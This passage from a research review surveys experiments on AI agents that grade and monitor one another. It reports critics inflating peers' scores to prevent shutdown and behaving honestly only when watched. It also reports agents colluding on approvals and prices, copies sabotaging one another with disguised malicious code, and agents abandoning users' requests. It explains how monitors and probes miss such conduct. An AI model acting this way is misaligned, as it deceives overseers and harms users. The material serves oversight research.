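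A lenient grader still provides some information. Suppose that one agent in ten does bad work, and that a fair grader fails 90% of the bad agents and 5% of the good ones. A pass then lowers the probability that an agent is bad from 10% to about 1%. If the grader turns half of its failing grades into passes, a pass lowers the probability only to about 6%. Its remaining failing grades are as informative as before, with a likelihood ratio of 18, because it passes the same proportion of good and bad agents that it would otherwise have failed.

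### Artificial scenarios, role-play and reluctance to harm

One objection is that the researchers' scenarios provoked the behaviour. In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers reported that when models in earlier experiments schemed to avoid their own shutdown, the scheming depended largely on prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. Without that language, it almost disappeared. Song told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language, which answers this version of the objection. But few companies give an agent a trust score for a colleague and then let it decide whether the colleague is shut down. The misbehaviour persisted when the team ran one scenario in agent software that companies use, but that scenario did not involve grading.

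Song's team lists role-play and imitation of patterns in the training data among the possible causes, and Song said they did not know which was right. The models' written reasoning makes simple incompetence unlikely, since Gemini 3 Flash weighed giving accurate scores against protecting its partner. But a model playing a loyal colleague might write the same thing. The amount of reasoning didn't have a consistent effect. In the replication, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less protective in a scenario about copying a peer's files.

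Reluctance to harm is a better-supported explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would shut down a peer, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. Across four models, critics protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI models, though the test could have missed a small difference. Reluctance to harm can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why critics would protect a trusted peer more than a distrusted one.

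If reluctance to harm is the main cause, an operator might get fairer grades by not telling the grader the consequences of a low grade. Models do not always take each other's side. In the DeepMind mathematics experiment, 24% of the agents objected to others' cheating.

### Approval that outlasted its rewards

The critics protected their peers without reward, whereas the agents that Cahyono studied had learned leniency from rewards and mostly kept it after the rewards stopped. The table gives the share of rounds in which both partners approved unverified work after various changes. In the last three rows, the rewards had stopped and Cahyono had deleted part of the agents' memory.

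| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each improper approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections deleted | 66% | 90–100%* | 90–100%* |

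\* 100% for DeepSeek and 90% for Gemini.

Pairs that had never received rewards did not approve unverified work, so the rewards started the habit. When Cahyono changed the rule to allow approval from a summary, pairs that had mostly rejected each other's work began approving it almost at once, so the agents were not simply repeating their past behavior.

After the rewards stopped, a newcomer that followed the rule replaced one partner. The remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference. An agent that treats a new partner as leniently as the old one is probably applying a lax standard of evidence rather than returning favors.

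While the rewards continued, even bringing in an agent that ran on a different model did little to prevent collusion. Joint approval returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 such runs. These rates may be higher than an operator would usually see, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun colluding within ten rounds, and all of them played the same game.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

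Potter's team found that some critics graded accurately when they thought humans were monitoring them and inflated scores when they thought nobody was. An operator might therefore prevent collusion by announcing that it is watching, but only while the agents believe the announcement.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, tested announcements in a simulated market. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The table shows their profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under full competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly.

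| Instructions to the agents | No announcement | Government monitors behaviour | Government monitors thoughts | Government monitors both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 44% | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Maximise profit, with a hint that cooperation pays | 32% | 37% | 62% | 32% |
| Collude | 61% | 60% | 53% | 59% |

Most of the changes, including the fall from 44% to 28%, are small compared with the margins of error. The rise from 32% to 62% is hard to explain by chance, though it is only one of nine comparisons. A DeepSeek model that read the agents' reasoning did not detect this rise, putting the probability of collusion at about 36% both with and without the announcement.

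Fines did little better. When another copy of the model acted as a warden and fined the firms about 4% of their profits, the figure fell only from 44% to 39%.

The results may not apply to more capable models. A plain instruction to avoid collusion cut GPT-5.4's figure from 20% to zero, while the small model, given the same instruction, charged even higher prices and earned less. The paper did not test announcements of monitoring on GPT-5.4.

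### Price-fixing, sabotage and truces

Anthropic saw similar collusion in a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Agents running on the same model do not always cooperate, however. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. An overseer who looked only at the files might have blamed the wrong agent.

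The outcome depended heavily on the model. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to choose the language, and the losers abandoned their users' requests. These contests were peaceful and open, but the users had not agreed to them.

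An overseer therefore has to distinguish honest coordination from collusion, and a detector may not be able to. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of AI agents that discussed a decision and then voted. Some agents followed secret instructions to steer the vote, others refused the same instructions, and a third group coordinated privately for honest reasons. A detector of unusual activity inside the model flagged 88% of the colluders, 85% of those who refused, and 76% of the honest coordinators, but only 19% of ordinary agents.

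A developer who tested this detector only on colluders and ordinary agents would calculate a likelihood ratio of 4.6. If 10% of agents collude, an alarm would raise the probability of collusion to 34%. But where innocent agents also coordinate, the ratio is about 1.2, and an alarm raises the probability to only 11%. An operator who shut down every flagged agent would also lose most of the agents that had refused to collude, which would have been valuable witnesses. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on innocent agents that behave like colluders.

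### Why similar models fail together

Agents can also miss the same wrongdoing without colluding. Copies of one model have learned the same things, so misleading evidence that fools one will probably fool another. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, and they often make the same mistakes too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

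independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected total of less than one if their errors had been independent.

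Other tests also found that models tend to make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98%. If an operator relies on a vote, the other agents can therefore outvote the one that has noticed the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of older models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for human forecasters.

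Similar models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so progress in AI may not solve this problem.

Using a monitor from another family, as Anderson recommends, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the share of false claims two models both accept depends on how often each is wrong, as well as on how their errors are related:

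shared misses = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and r is the correlation between their errors. If two monitors each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, but halving each monitor's error rate instead reduces it to 2%.

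Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations, within and between model families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Switching families lowered the measured rate of shared misses only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An operator choosing a second monitor should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

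Comparing reports works better when the sources are separate. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout saw part of the truth, and one lied at a set rate. Mythos 5 made the right choice about 85% of the time no matter how often that scout lied, while Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

### Leniency towards a model's own family

A judge can also be more generous to models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers written by other models. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than outside judges did.

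Familiarity may explain much of this. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers controlled for that. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, since more than half of the verdicts changed when the two answers were swapped.

Better-known models show the same tendency. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared scores from GPT and Claude judges with human scores and found that the judges favored models from their own family. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical answers, including their own, and found that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

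The bias can be much larger when a model reviews something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to assess the same actions in different settings. Models rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when a user presented it in a new one. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Just telling the model that it had written the code did not have this effect. An operator that has to use the same model as worker and reviewer can remove this particular bias by starting the review in a new conversation. The reviewer will still tend to miss whatever the worker missed, much as a second adviser with the same bias adds nothing in Krishna and Morgan's model.
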